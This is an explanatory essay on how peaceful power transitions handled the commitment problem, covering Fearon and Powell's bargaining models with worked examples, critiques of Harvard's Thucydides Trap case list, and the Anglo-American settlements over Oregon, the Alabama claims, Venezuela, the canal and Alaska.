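# How peaceful power transitions managed the inability to commit to future restraint

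## Why a rising state's promise of restraint is hard to believe

A power transition is a period in which one state, the rising state, gains power relative to another, the declining state, and sometimes overtakes it. The declining state may remain the stronger of the two for a long time. Some transitions ended in major wars, but others were peaceful. The best known peaceful transition is the one from Britain to the United States in the decades around 1900.

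A transition can end in war even when neither government wants one. The rising state may sincerely offer terms that the declining state would accept, but no court or police force can hold it to them once it has grown stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. A declining state that attacks now because it expects to be weaker later is fighting a preventive war.

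### Why war is a puzzle

War kills people and consumes money on both sides, whoever wins. The political scientist James Fearon starts from this fact in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If two states are going to end up with some division of a territory after a war, they could agree on the same division beforehand and keep everything the war would have destroyed. An explanation of war between sensible governments therefore has to show what stopped them from making such a deal, and Fearon found that most of the usual explanations do not. The absence of a world government, for example, explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose to fight when a less destructive settlement is available.

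He illustrates the point with two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Both players therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

For any chance p that a state would win a war, both sides prefer peace when that state's share lies between p minus its own cost of war and p plus its rival's cost. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

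The argument rests on fairly modest assumptions. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, there must be one true chance of victory (even if the two sides estimate it differently), and it must be possible to divide the thing in dispute. States can often add money or other concessions to a bargain even when the thing itself seems hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy place. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two states could even hold a lottery for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

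Fearon finds two main reasons why sensible states fail to reach a bargain that would avoid war. One is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have good reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a boast, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

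The other reason is the commitment problem, and Powell argues that secrecy alone is not a sufficient explanation. In the standard models of secrecy, a state that knows exactly what its rival will settle for always prefers conceding to fighting, however large the concession, because conceding avoids the losses of war. Britain did not behave this way in 1939. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident about whom they were dealing with and less willing to satisfy him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Long civil wars also raise doubts about secrecy as an explanation. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and after a few years of fighting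 the two sides usually know each other's abilities well.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will go up next year and stay up. It will then demand a larger share of whatever is in dispute, and the declining state will concede because it is now less likely to win a war. Both governments can foresee this. The rising state would like to promise today that it will not press its advantage, since a believable promise could prevent an attack while it is still weak. But once it is stronger, keeping the promise would mean taking less than it could get by asking.

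Fearon writes that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great leverage over a country that relied on it. The problem can arise even when each government understands the other perfectly and knows that the other would also like to avoid a war.

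The declining state also cannot commit to fight next year rather than give in to larger demands, because by then giving in will be the better choice. If it could, its rival would gain no extra leverage by growing, and the declining state would have no reason to fight this year.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian leaders thought that a pro-Slav policy there endangered their empire's internal stability. Russia could in principle have promised to hold back, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." He concludes that fear of decline made Germany readier to risk a war but probably did not cause the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have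 hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, went much further and held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same problem in domestic politics, using a model of coups developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A government of the poor wants to stop a rich elite from seizing power during an economic slump. One year of low taxes is not enough to buy the elite off, so the government would have to promise low taxes for years. But once the economy recovers, a coup is no longer worthwhile for the elite, and the government has no reason to keep taxes low. The elite foresees this and stages a coup during the slump.

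*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligent AI and treats the commitment problem as the more serious of his two causes of war.

### How large a shift has to be

In the coup model, the problem arises because one year's payment is not enough, and Powell shows that this is true in general. A rising state can always hand over something now and promise something later that it would have no reason to take back. War follows when the transfer and the promise together are worth less to the declining state than fighting immediately.

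To state the condition, let the whole disputed good be worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war with chance p today and p' from the next period on. War would cause losses of cD for the declining state and cR for the rising state, measured as shares of the good. The future has a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, and today has a weight of 1 − δ.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − cD. If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive today is everything, which is worth 1 − δ once weighted. Its later share is harder to pin down. In the next period the rising state could fight and expect (1 − p') − cR, so it will never settle for less than that. The rest of the good is p' + cR, and this is the largest later share that the rising state can credibly promise. The declining state therefore fights if

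p − cD > (1 − δ) + δ(p' + cR).

Suppose a declining state still has a probability p = 0.8 of winning a war, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and δ is 0.9, so that today counts for a tenth of the total. War now is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 to the declining state. If its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.3, it can later get at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 without war, because the rising state would fight rather than concede more. Even if it gets everything today, peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.7, peace can be worth as much as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so it does not fight.

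War in the bad case destroys a fifth of the value, leaving the declining state with 0.70 and the rising state with 0.10. A lasting division of 0.75 to 0.25 would make both better off. Both states know this, and neither has miscalculated or hidden anything, but the rising state cannot commit to accepting 0.25 once it is strong enough to get at least 0.6.

With these numbers, the turning point is a later chance of about 0.57, a fall of about 0.23. That fall is slightly larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, 0.2, and the difference shrinks to zero as the weight on the future approaches 1. This illustrates Powell's central result that, if the states are patient enough, war is certain when power shifts in one period by more than the combined costs of war.

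A smaller shift in power makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. The calculation above gives the declining state the best possible later deal, in which it keeps everything that both sides save by not fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state instead makes the demands, and it pushes until its rival is just short of going to war, which leaves the declining state with only p' − cD. The mild fall to 0.7 is then dangerous too, because peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 to the declining state, less than the 0.70 from war. The risk of war therefore depends on how hard the rising state will bargain as well as how strong it will be.

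Some shifts in power come from the bargain itself. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. On Fearon's reading, a main reason was that the Finns believed he would use the islands to press for more. In Powell's account of Fearon's later work, a state can give up land slice by slice without war, so long as each slice changes the military odds only slightly. War becomes possible when one piece, such as a mountain pass or a river line, changes the odds sharply. Powell treats surprise attack as the same kind of problem. Where striking first brings a large advantage, a government that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which is a sudden shift of power even if neither side has built new weapons.

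### Slow shifts

Powell suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he admitted that plausible numbers for such a simple model are very hard to find. In his later survey he added that a state losing ground can offset part of the loss by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he could offer came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature tend to lock in their policies while they can. That is a very different setting from war between great powers, and Powell called the overall importance of the mechanism "an open question."

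Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, models shifts in power that run over any number of periods instead of looking at one step at a time. He finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war.

The running example shows why. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as before, but in five steps of 0.1. Each step is well below the critical 0.23. But the rising state doesn't have to settle for what it could win at the next step, because it can wait until the fifth, when its own chance of winning has reached 0.7. Even if the declining state received everything until then, those five periods would carry only 41 percent of the total weight, and afterwards its best credible share would be 0.4, the same as in the sudden case. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.65 to the declining state, while war is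 still worth 0.70, so it fights at the start.

If the same fall is spread over ten periods, peace can be worth 0.79, which is enough to prevent the war. A slower decline therefore helps, but the declining state has to consider the whole decline it expects, because it can learn little from a small loss this year.

### What could restore peace

A government might try to change any term in the condition. In the dangerous case described earlier, the declining state's chance is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in one step.

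The most direct remedy is to make the shift in power smaller or slower. Arms limits do this by restricting the weapons a rising state can acquire with its growing wealth. A grand bargain is meant to stop the shift altogether by offering the rising state one generous settlement, backed by a threat of war, in return for ending its military build-up. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give up some of its new strength if this saves it from attack. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation" in this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and sometimes did.

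Peace would also be easier to keep if war were more destructive. If each side's losses from fighting rose from 0.1 to 0.23, the declining state could get about 0.58 from peace, compared with 0.57 from war. The rising state's losses matter as much as the declining state's, or nearly as much, because a rising state that would lose more in a later war can credibly promise a larger share to avoid one. Alliances can raise these losses, since whoever attacks one member may have to fight the others.

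Permanently larger armies can raise the cost of war, but they also make peace more expensive. Powell treats this expense as a separate cause of war, because a state that can deter its rival indefinitely may still prefer to fight once if winning would let it stop paying for deterrence. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the unending cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider choosing the moment for war itself. Arms limits can also help by making peace cheaper for both sides.

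The declining state would also keep the peace if its later share did not depend on its power. In the example, it needs a secure two-thirds of the good, but its own strength would get it 40 percent at best. Territorial settlements help secure its share by fixing who owns what before the balance of power changes, which leaves the stronger state with less to reopen. Binding alliances limit what their members can do alone, which makes it harder for a rising member to turn its strength into demands. Shared institutions can give the declining state votes and legal rights that it keeps as its military power declines.

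All three face the original difficulty, because a state strong enough to demand a new division may also be strong enough to leave the alliance or ignore the vote. A treaty that only records the promise doesn't make it more believable. Something has to leave the rising state worse off if it breaks the promise, or put the declining state's share out of its reach. Powell mentions outside help as one possibility. For instance, aid from a third party can increase what the weaker bargainer is able to offer.

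Peace also depends on what the declining state believes. The condition assumes that the rising state will take everything its strength allows, but a declining state that perceives little threat does not expect this. Suppose it thinks that a restrained rival would leave it 0.8 of the good and an unrestrained one only 0.4. It will keep the peace if it thinks the chance of restraint is at least two in three. Fearon's argument gives it reason to doubt that restraint is so likely. He thought that a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a bolder Balkan policy whatever its wider ambitions, because Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate it. A friendly government faces the same temptation as a hostile one wherever the rising and declining states want the same thing. Trust is easier to justify where their aims do not conflict, because the rising state then has little to gain from using its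 new power against the other.

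## Which power transitions ended without war

A peaceful transition can show how states manage the commitment problem only if the two states faced that problem. Some rivals stayed at peace because the balance of power between them hardly changed, and others because the declining state had no realistic way to fight. A treaty signed in such a case may look like the reason for peace even though it contributed little.

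### The Harvard list

The best known collection of cases is the *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which the political scientist Graham Allison and his colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center compiled and which accompanies his book *Destined for War* (2017). Allison uses "Thucydides's Trap" to mean the danger of war when a rising state threatens to displace a leading one. The name comes from the ancient historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. The file lists sixteen such rivalries since the late fifteenth century, twelve of which ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century, the United States and the Soviet Union from the 1940s to the 1980s, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany since 1990.

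According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Harvard's researchers read general histories and noted the rivalries that historians had identified. They used one reference work, *The New Cambridge Modern History*, to settle serious disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They applied no fixed measure of "rise" or "rule" and concede that no agreed measure of national power exists.

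Graduate students and faculty at New York University later set out to replicate the Harvard project. They complained that Harvard had not formally defined "rising power" and "ruling power", had stated no clear research question and relied mainly on one reference work. They also wanted to study the quality of relations between two states instead of war, because diplomatic tension and economic competition often come before fighting does.

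The complaint about the reference work is a little unfair, since the Harvard group consulted several general histories and cites specialist works for each case. The missing definitions are a bigger problem, because without them other researchers can't be sure of finding the same sixteen cases in the same five centuries.

The twelve wars are also a mixed group. The list counts the Second World War twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. In a preventive war the declining state attacks, but Japan, which the list treats as the rising state, struck first against Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. Twelve wars in sixteen cases therefore do not measure how often the commitment problem leads to war.

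### One peaceful case or four

The foreign-policy scholar Kori Schake accepts only one of the four exceptions, the transition from Britain to the United States. Her book *Safe Passage* (2017) examines nine points of tension between the two countries, from 1823 to the Second World War, and calls theirs the only peaceful transition of hegemonic power in history. In a London talk transcribed in the Henry Jackson Society's *Safe Passage* (2018), she recalled that she had planned to compare five peaceful transitions but found only one.

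Schake counts fewer cases because she defines hegemony more strictly. According to a review in the magazine Providence (2019), she uses the word to mean the ability to set and enforce the rules of international relations, which takes more than the largest economy or army. The Soviet Union never took that position from the United States. Schake also rejects the German case, arguing that the same country guaranteed the security of Germany and all its neighbours.

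However, a commitment problem can arise without a change of hegemon, or even a change in rank. Schake's definition is right for studying how world leadership changes hands, but it excludes cases that could still show how states cope with promises they cannot enforce.

### Three tests

Three questions help sort the cases. The first is whether power really shifted. The second is whether the declining state could have fought with some chance of success while it was still strong. If it could not, peace was its best option. The third is whether the declining state feared that the rising state would later exploit its greater strength. A "no" to the third question could mean either that the declining state had nothing to fear or that something removed a fear it once had.

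#### Portugal and Spain

Columbus's first voyage quickly made Spain a serious rival to Portugal for overseas empire, although nobody yet knew how much land lay across the Atlantic. Portugal was already worried that Spain, after completing its conquest of Granada in 1492, would carry the war into North Africa. Portugal's prospects in a war were poor. The two sides had fought to a near stalemate in the 1470s, and the Belfer Center cites a judgement that King John II knew his country was in a poor position to fight again. Spain was also short of money and troops. The two crowns divided their claims in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494. Because the pope could excommunicate a king, they had a reason few later rivals have had to respect such a division.

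#### Britain and the United States

The shift in power was largest between Britain and the United States. Angus Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* estimates that in 1870 British output was about $100 billion and American output $98 billion, in 1990 prices. By 1913 British output had grown to $225 billion, or about 1.9 percent a year, and American output to $517 billion, or about 3.9 percent a year.

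The shift in manufacturing was even sharper. According to League of Nations figures in the Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 31.8 percent in 1870 to 14.0 percent in 1913, while the American share rose from 23.3 to 35.8 percent. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives a different series, whose levels do not closely match these. In that series, the United States overtook Britain between 1880, when Britain led by 22.9 to 14.7 percent, and 1900, when it trailed by 18.5 to 23.6 percent.

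American naval power grew later than American wealth, so for some years Britain could still have beaten its richer rival. Schake told the Henry Jackson Society that the United States would without question have lost a war in 1895, when the two countries quarrelled over the border of Venezuela. Britain had an even better opportunity during the American Civil War. Lord Salisbury, as prime minister, later regretted that Britain had not intervened then to reduce American power to a manageable size, and added that "two such chances are not given to a nation". By 1901 the navy's civilian head was warning that the Americans could build a larger fleet than Britain's whenever they chose to pay for it. In 1904 its professional head thought that a war would end in "overwhelming and humiliating defeat" for Britain.

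The test of fear gives a less clear result. In January 1896 Salisbury told his finance minister that war with America in the near future had become more than a possibility. By the end of 1903, according to the historian Anne Orde, whom the Belfer Center quotes, Britain had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska through a series of concessions for which it received nothing in return. The theory expects a rising state to use its strength in much this way. Yet British leaders prepared less and less for a war with the United States, so they either expected its demands to stop at a tolerable point or had greater dangers to think about.

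#### The United States and the Soviet Union

Soviet output never overtook American output, though this was not obvious at the time. Official figures showed average Soviet growth of 7 percent a year between 1950 and 1970, and Paul Samuelson projected in his best-selling economics textbook that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one by the mid-1980s. Militarily, however, the Soviet Union did gain on the United States. It ended the American atomic monopoly by testing a bomb in 1949, and it passed the United States in military spending in the early 1970s.

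American leaders knew they had a strong reason to act early. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, notes that Americans considered preventive war between 1949 and 1954, the period of Eisenhower's letter to Dulles. Many policymakers also feared later exploitation because they believed that Stalin meant to dominate Europe. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to the commitment problem as Fearon and Powell describe it. Most historians credit the prospect of nuclear destruction for the peace, which held only between the two main rivals. They took opposite sides in wars in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere.

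#### Britain, France and Germany

Reunification in 1990 made Germany the most populous country in western Europe, and it later became the strongest political voice on the continent. German leaders chose not to build armed forces to match, so the shift was mainly economic and political. Margaret Thatcher still told President George H. W. Bush privately that "the Germans will get in peace what Hitler could not get in war." She feared the terms of a future peace, much as Fearon says declining states generally do. But Britain and France had no realistic option of fighting an ally under the same American protection. The case can therefore show how states calm a fear of exploitation, but not how they avoid a preventive war that one of them might have chosen.

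| Declining and rising state | Did power shift? | Could the declining state have fought with some success? | Did it fear later exploitation? | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Spain, 1490s | Yes, though the scale was unknown | Doubtful; both were short of means | Yes | A division of territory with the pope's authority behind it |
| Britain and the United States, about 1870–1914 | Yes, and the rising state overtook | Yes, until about 1900 | Partly | Territorial concessions and a low perceived threat |
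| United States and Soviet Union, 1940s–1980s | Yes in weapons; no overtaking in output | Yes, in the early years | Yes | Nuclear deterrence, later with arms limits |
| Britain and France, and Germany, after 1990 | Yes in economic and political weight, little in arms | Not a realistic option | Yes, at first | A common protector and shared institutions |

The Anglo-American case is the only one in which the rising state overtook a rival that had earlier had a good chance of winning a war against it. Fear was stronger in the American-Soviet case, but the remedy depended on nuclear weapons. The other two cases help explain how particular arrangements worked, but they are much weaker evidence that those arrangements prevented a war.

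### Do expected shifts lead to war?

Four cases cannot show how often shifting power leads to war. The question is also hard to answer with larger statistical studies, because the theory is about what leaders expect, and most data record only the power states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) used a statistical model's predictions of each state's future power to stand in for leaders' expectations. They found that a state becomes more likely to start a war against another when the other's expected future chance of winning rises.

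Bell and Johnson's result supports the theory, but their measure accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in conflict. The low figure doesn't count much against the theory, because war is rare and nearly any single cause of a rare event explains little of the variation. For example, a factor that is present in half of all pairs of states and triples their yearly risk of war, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, would explain only about a twentieth of 1 percent. The theory also predicts peace for many expected shifts in power. The finding is therefore good evidence that the danger exists, but it does little to predict whether a particular pair of states will fight.

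### The peaceful cases that lists leave out

The Harvard researchers argue that their list is free of selection bias because they tried to include every case since 1500 instead of a sample. That is true only if they could recognise a case without knowing how it ended. They began with rivalries that historians had already identified, and historians write more about rivals who fought or nearly did. Two states that settled their differences early may never be described as rivals. Steve Chan's *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* lists selection bias among its objections to this kind of argument.

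Harvard's list of cases omits Japan's rapid economic growth in the 1980s, which ended peacefully, and the Anglo-Russian settlement of 1907 over Central Asia. Adding eight peaceful cases would lower the list's rate of war from three-quarters to half. Most of its cases are European. In *Beyond Power Transitions*, Ma and Kang examine 1,500 years of East Asian history and conclude that it draws attention to the domestic dangers facing great powers more than to their relative rise and decline.

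The rate of war differs greatly when cases are chosen by a different rule. In *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (Belfer Center, 2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent looked for every great power since 1870 that had fallen in the ranking by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. They found eighteen cases, and there was a war close to the transition in only one to four of them (6 to 22 percent). Most of the declining states cut back their commitments instead.

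Zelikow points out that this list, which ranks states by output, also leaves out German fears of decline in 1914, because Germany had not lost its place. The list therefore excludes the central example in Fearon's account of preventive war. Neither 75 percent nor 6 to 22 percent measures how likely war is when a declining state is offered a promise it cannot trust.

Missing cases can also make a successful remedy look like a failure. Suppose twenty pairs of states settle their borders early in a transition. Fifteen get along so quietly that no historian calls them rivals. The other five become rivals, and three of those go to war. Anyone working from a list of rivalries would conclude that early settlements fail three times in five, when they failed three times in twenty.

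Studying only the peaceful cases is misleading, because a remedy that appears in all of them may be just as common in the cases that ended in war. Britain conceded to American demands around 1900 and to Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. Both times it was trying to satisfy a rising state, so concessions alone cannot explain why only one of the two rivalries ended in peace.

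## Territorial settlements between Britain and the United States

Between 1846 and 1903 Britain and the United States settled five disputes that might have led to war. They concerned the border of Oregon, American losses in the Civil War, the border of Venezuela, the right to build a canal through Central America, and the border of Alaska. Britain made most of the concessions.

### Why a border can help where a promise fails

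If two states settle a dispute early, the rising state has one less thing to demand later. A border also takes effect at once, whereas a rising state has to keep a promise of restraint year after year. Once both governments have marked a border and their people live on their own sides of it, moving it usually takes an invasion, which is expensive and alarms the neighbours.

The declining state may also satisfy the rising state by giving up land, so that the rising state has less reason to use its new strength. But this only helps if the rising state wants a limited amount of land and the land does not make it much stronger.

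In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states repeatedly dividing land that makes its owner stronger. In each round, one state demands a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The land each side holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next round, so a state that gives way loses land and also bargains from a weaker position afterwards.

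Suppose a war would hurt the conceding state as much as losing a tenth of the whole territory, and the future has a weight of 0.9, as in the earlier examples. If land had no effect on military strength, the other state could demand an extra tenth at once, but would then have to stop because any further demand would mean war. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the other state makes smaller demands but keeps making them. The conceding state gives up only 1 percent of the territory in each round because it is also protecting its future strength. If it starts with half the territory, it has nothing left after fifty rounds.

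If land matters less in war, so that an extra 10 percent of it adds only 5 points to the chance of winning, the demands shrink from round to round and level off when the demanding state holds 70 percent. By then the conceding state has lost more land than strength, and it would rather fight than give up more.

Neither version leads to war, because no single slice of territory changes the military odds sharply. Fearon gives the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, as an example of territory that would. Powell (2006) treats the fate of Czechoslovakia in the 1938 Munich crisis as the same kind of problem.

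Territory is the only source of military power in Fearon's model. American power grew mainly from industry and population at home, and Britain could not have slowed that growth by refusing to move a border. His objection therefore applies to a British concession only if it added much to the strength the United States would have had anyway.

### Oregon, 1846

Britain and the United States had shared sovereignty over Oregon, a thinly settled region west of the Rocky Mountains, for about 25 years when President James Polk declared that Britain had no right to govern there. Schake told the Henry Jackson Society that Polk backed down only when Britain began marching soldiers west from Ontario and assembling a fleet to bombard cities on the American east coast. Polk also wanted land from Mexico, so a war with Britain would have come at a bad time.

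The two governments signed a compromise on 15 June 1846. The *Treaty with Great Britain, in Regard to Limits Westward* extended the existing border along the 49th parallel to the coast and then south around Vancouver Island. Britain kept all of Vancouver Island but gave up its claim to the land between the parallel and the lower Columbia River, which now makes up much of Washington state.

The treaty also let the Hudson's Bay Company, a British fur-trading firm, keep using the Columbia freely, and it protected British property south of the new border. These rights were less secure than possession of the island because they depended on how the American government behaved later. Washington could even buy out one British company's farms, at an agreed valuation, if it decided they were of public importance.

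The land made the United States stronger by giving it Pacific harbours two years before it acquired California. Schake thinks, however, that Polk could have gained the region without a crisis if he had waited for American settlers to fill it. If she is right, Britain gave up land it was likely to lose anyway, and got a firm border for the rest while its fleet could still intimidate an American president.

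The treaty's wording left one dispute open. It ran the border through "the middle of the channel" between Vancouver Island and the mainland, but the San Juan Islands lie in that channel, with navigable water on both sides. Both countries claimed the islands and did not settle the dispute for another 26 years.

### The Treaty of Washington, 1871

During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, the breakaway South. The most famous was the *Alabama*, which attacked Northern merchant ships. After the war, the United States demanded compensation. According to the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, the two governments signed a treaty in Washington on 8 May 1871, and the Senate approved it sixteen days later.

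The treaty sent several quarrels to arbitration, in which the two sides agree beforehand to accept the decision of outsiders or a mixed panel. In 1872 a tribunal in Geneva awarded the United States $15.5 million for the *Alabama* claims. Britain paid, and expressed regret for the ships' escape without admitting guilt. The same year the German emperor, as arbitrator, gave the San Juan Islands to the United States. In 1877 a commission in Halifax ordered the United States to pay Britain $5.5 million for fishing in Canadian waters, more than a third of what Britain had paid for the *Alabama* claims.

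These concessions hardly weakened Britain. A single payment gave the United States no lasting leverage over Britain, and the American navy stayed small for years. The treaty also required neutral countries to take proper care to stop anyone on their territory from building warships for one side in a war. That rule counted against Britain at Geneva, but it could help protect Britain's large merchant fleet in any later war in which the United States stayed neutral. Britain also kept Canada, and American officials mostly stopped talking about annexing it.

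### Venezuela, 1895 to 1899

The next crisis was over the border between Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana, where the United States had no claim of its own. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland insisted that Britain accept arbitration, and he threatened to use every means in his power to resist any British occupation of the disputed land. The British government first rejected his right to interfere and then gave way.

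The resulting treaty of 1897 between Britain and Venezuela, reproduced in *Guyana's Western Border*, created a tribunal of five jurists, two of them named on Britain's behalf. In October 1899 the tribunal awarded Britain about 90 percent of the disputed territory.

Britain thus kept most of the land but conceded that the United States could intervene in a quarrel between a European power and a Latin American state, which made later American intervention in the region easier to justify. The military balance did not change. The United States accepted an award that went heavily against the country it had supported, which suggests that it cared more about its right to be consulted than about where the border ran.

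The award lasted a long time but did not settle the question permanently. According to Kaieteur News (2026), Guyana's lawyers told the International Court of Justice that Venezuela had accepted the border for more than 60 years before challenging the award in 1962. Venezuela now argues that the arbitration treaty was made through coercion and without its knowledge. The hearings ended on 11 May 2026, and Guyana's prime minister suggested in Caribbean Today's *Guyana Confident of Victory as ICJ Prepares Ruling in Venezuela Border Case* (2026) that a ruling could come between November 2026 and January 2027. The challenge came from the country with the least influence over the original deal, while the United States never tried to reopen it.

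### The canal and Alaska, 1901 to 1903

Under the Clayton-Bulwer Treaty of 1850, neither Britain nor the United States could have exclusive control of a canal through Central America. By the end of the century the United States wanted to build one alone and threatened to abandon the treaty. The Senate approved a replacement by 55 votes to 18 on 20 December 1900 (Voteview, *56th Congress > Senate > Vote 98*). But the senators had changed the text, and Britain refused the new version. In November 1901 Britain signed the Hay-Pauncefote Treaty, which let the United States build and run the canal by itself.

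The canal concession strengthened the United States more than any other. After the canal opened in 1914, American warships could move between the Atlantic and the Pacific without sailing around South America. The canal resembles Fearon's strategic ground, which on his account a declining state might fight to avoid giving up. But it gave the United States no new way to attack Britain itself, and Britain was already losing the means to challenge the American navy in nearby waters.

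In return Britain kept the right for its ships to use the canal on equal terms. This right rested on an American promise about future behaviour, which Congress soon tested. In 1912 it exempted American coastal shipping from the tolls, and Britain protested that this broke the treaty. President Woodrow Wilson agreed, and Congress repealed the exemption in 1914. The United States therefore kept its word after it had become the stronger country, although it gave up little by doing so.

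The last dispute concerned the strip of coast that runs south from Alaska alongside Canada. Gold discoveries in the Yukon had made its harbours valuable, and in 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry to the area. The *Convention between the United States and Great Britain* (1903), signed on 24 January, gave the decision to six "impartial jurists of repute", three chosen by each side. Roosevelt chose his secretary of war and two senators, and the British side consisted of England's Lord Chief Justice and two Canadians.

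The Alaska boundary tribunal had six members and no umpire, so the United States could not lose unless one of its own appointees changed sides. In October 1903 the English judge voted with the three Americans, and the two Canadian members refused to sign the decision. The United States kept an unbroken coastline, which cut the Yukon off from the sea, and Canada received two of four disputed islands farther south. The concession harmed Canada but took nothing that Britain's own defence depended on, and many Canadians concluded that London had traded their interests for American goodwill.

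### Whether one concession led to the next

Some people in Britain expected the concessions to backfire. The *Saturday Review*, a London weekly, warned that "perpetual surrender only means further demands". The order of events seems to support this warning, because the demand over the canal came within about three years of the retreat over Venezuela, and the dispute over Alaska reached a crisis soon after.

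*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) argues that Britain's concessions were still sensible. In his model, a state faces one challenger after another, and fighting the first uses up resources that it needs to deter the second. If a fight would use up a lot of resources and the prize is small, even a determined state gives way, so other rivals learn little about its resolve when it does. For example, France did not treat Britain as weak after it gave way over Venezuela. When French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

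Treisman compares this with seventeenth-century Spain, which fought wherever its reputation seemed to be at stake. A war in Italy forced Spain to cut funding for its army in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. Despite Spain's show of determination, the Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628.

Treisman stresses the Boer War in South Africa, which required 300,000 British troops at its height, as a reason for the concessions. That war began in 1899, so it can help explain the canal treaty but not the earlier retreat over Venezuela, when France and Russia were the greater worry. He also thinks Britain would have struggled to win a war against the United States in these years, whereas Schake is certain the Americans would have lost one in 1895. Either way, Britain would have lost far more in a war over the Venezuelan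 border than the land was worth to it.

However, most of this evidence concerns Britain's other rivals, while in a commitment problem the danger comes from the state that receives the concession. Here Treisman relies on the political scientist Stephen Rock, who found no evidence that giving way on one matter "elicited harsher demands on another". This is plausible because the later disputes had causes unrelated to Venezuela. The war with Spain in 1898 showed Americans the military value of a canal, and the discovery of gold made the Alaskan border worth arguing about. The demands also stopped after 1903, when the United States was stronger than ever. In the version of Fearon's model where gaining land directly increases a state's power, they would have continued.

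### Arbitration without a general treaty

Arbitration was the closest thing Britain and the United States had to a shared institution in this period. It gave the weaker side in a dispute something other than force to rely on, and it let a government give way to a tribunal instead of to a foreign threat. The UK Parliament's *Convention between Great Britain and the United States* shows that on 8 February 1896 the two countries agreed to arbitrate British claims over seal hunting in the Bering Sea, even though the Venezuelan crisis was unresolved.

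But each of these arbitrations needed a new agreement, and a state that expected to lose could refuse to make one. In January 1897 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, and the British ambassador, Julian Pauncefote, signed a treaty that would have made arbitration the rule. Cleveland, in *Special Message*, told the Senate that the treaty would make war between the two countries "a remote possibility" and make settling disputes routine.

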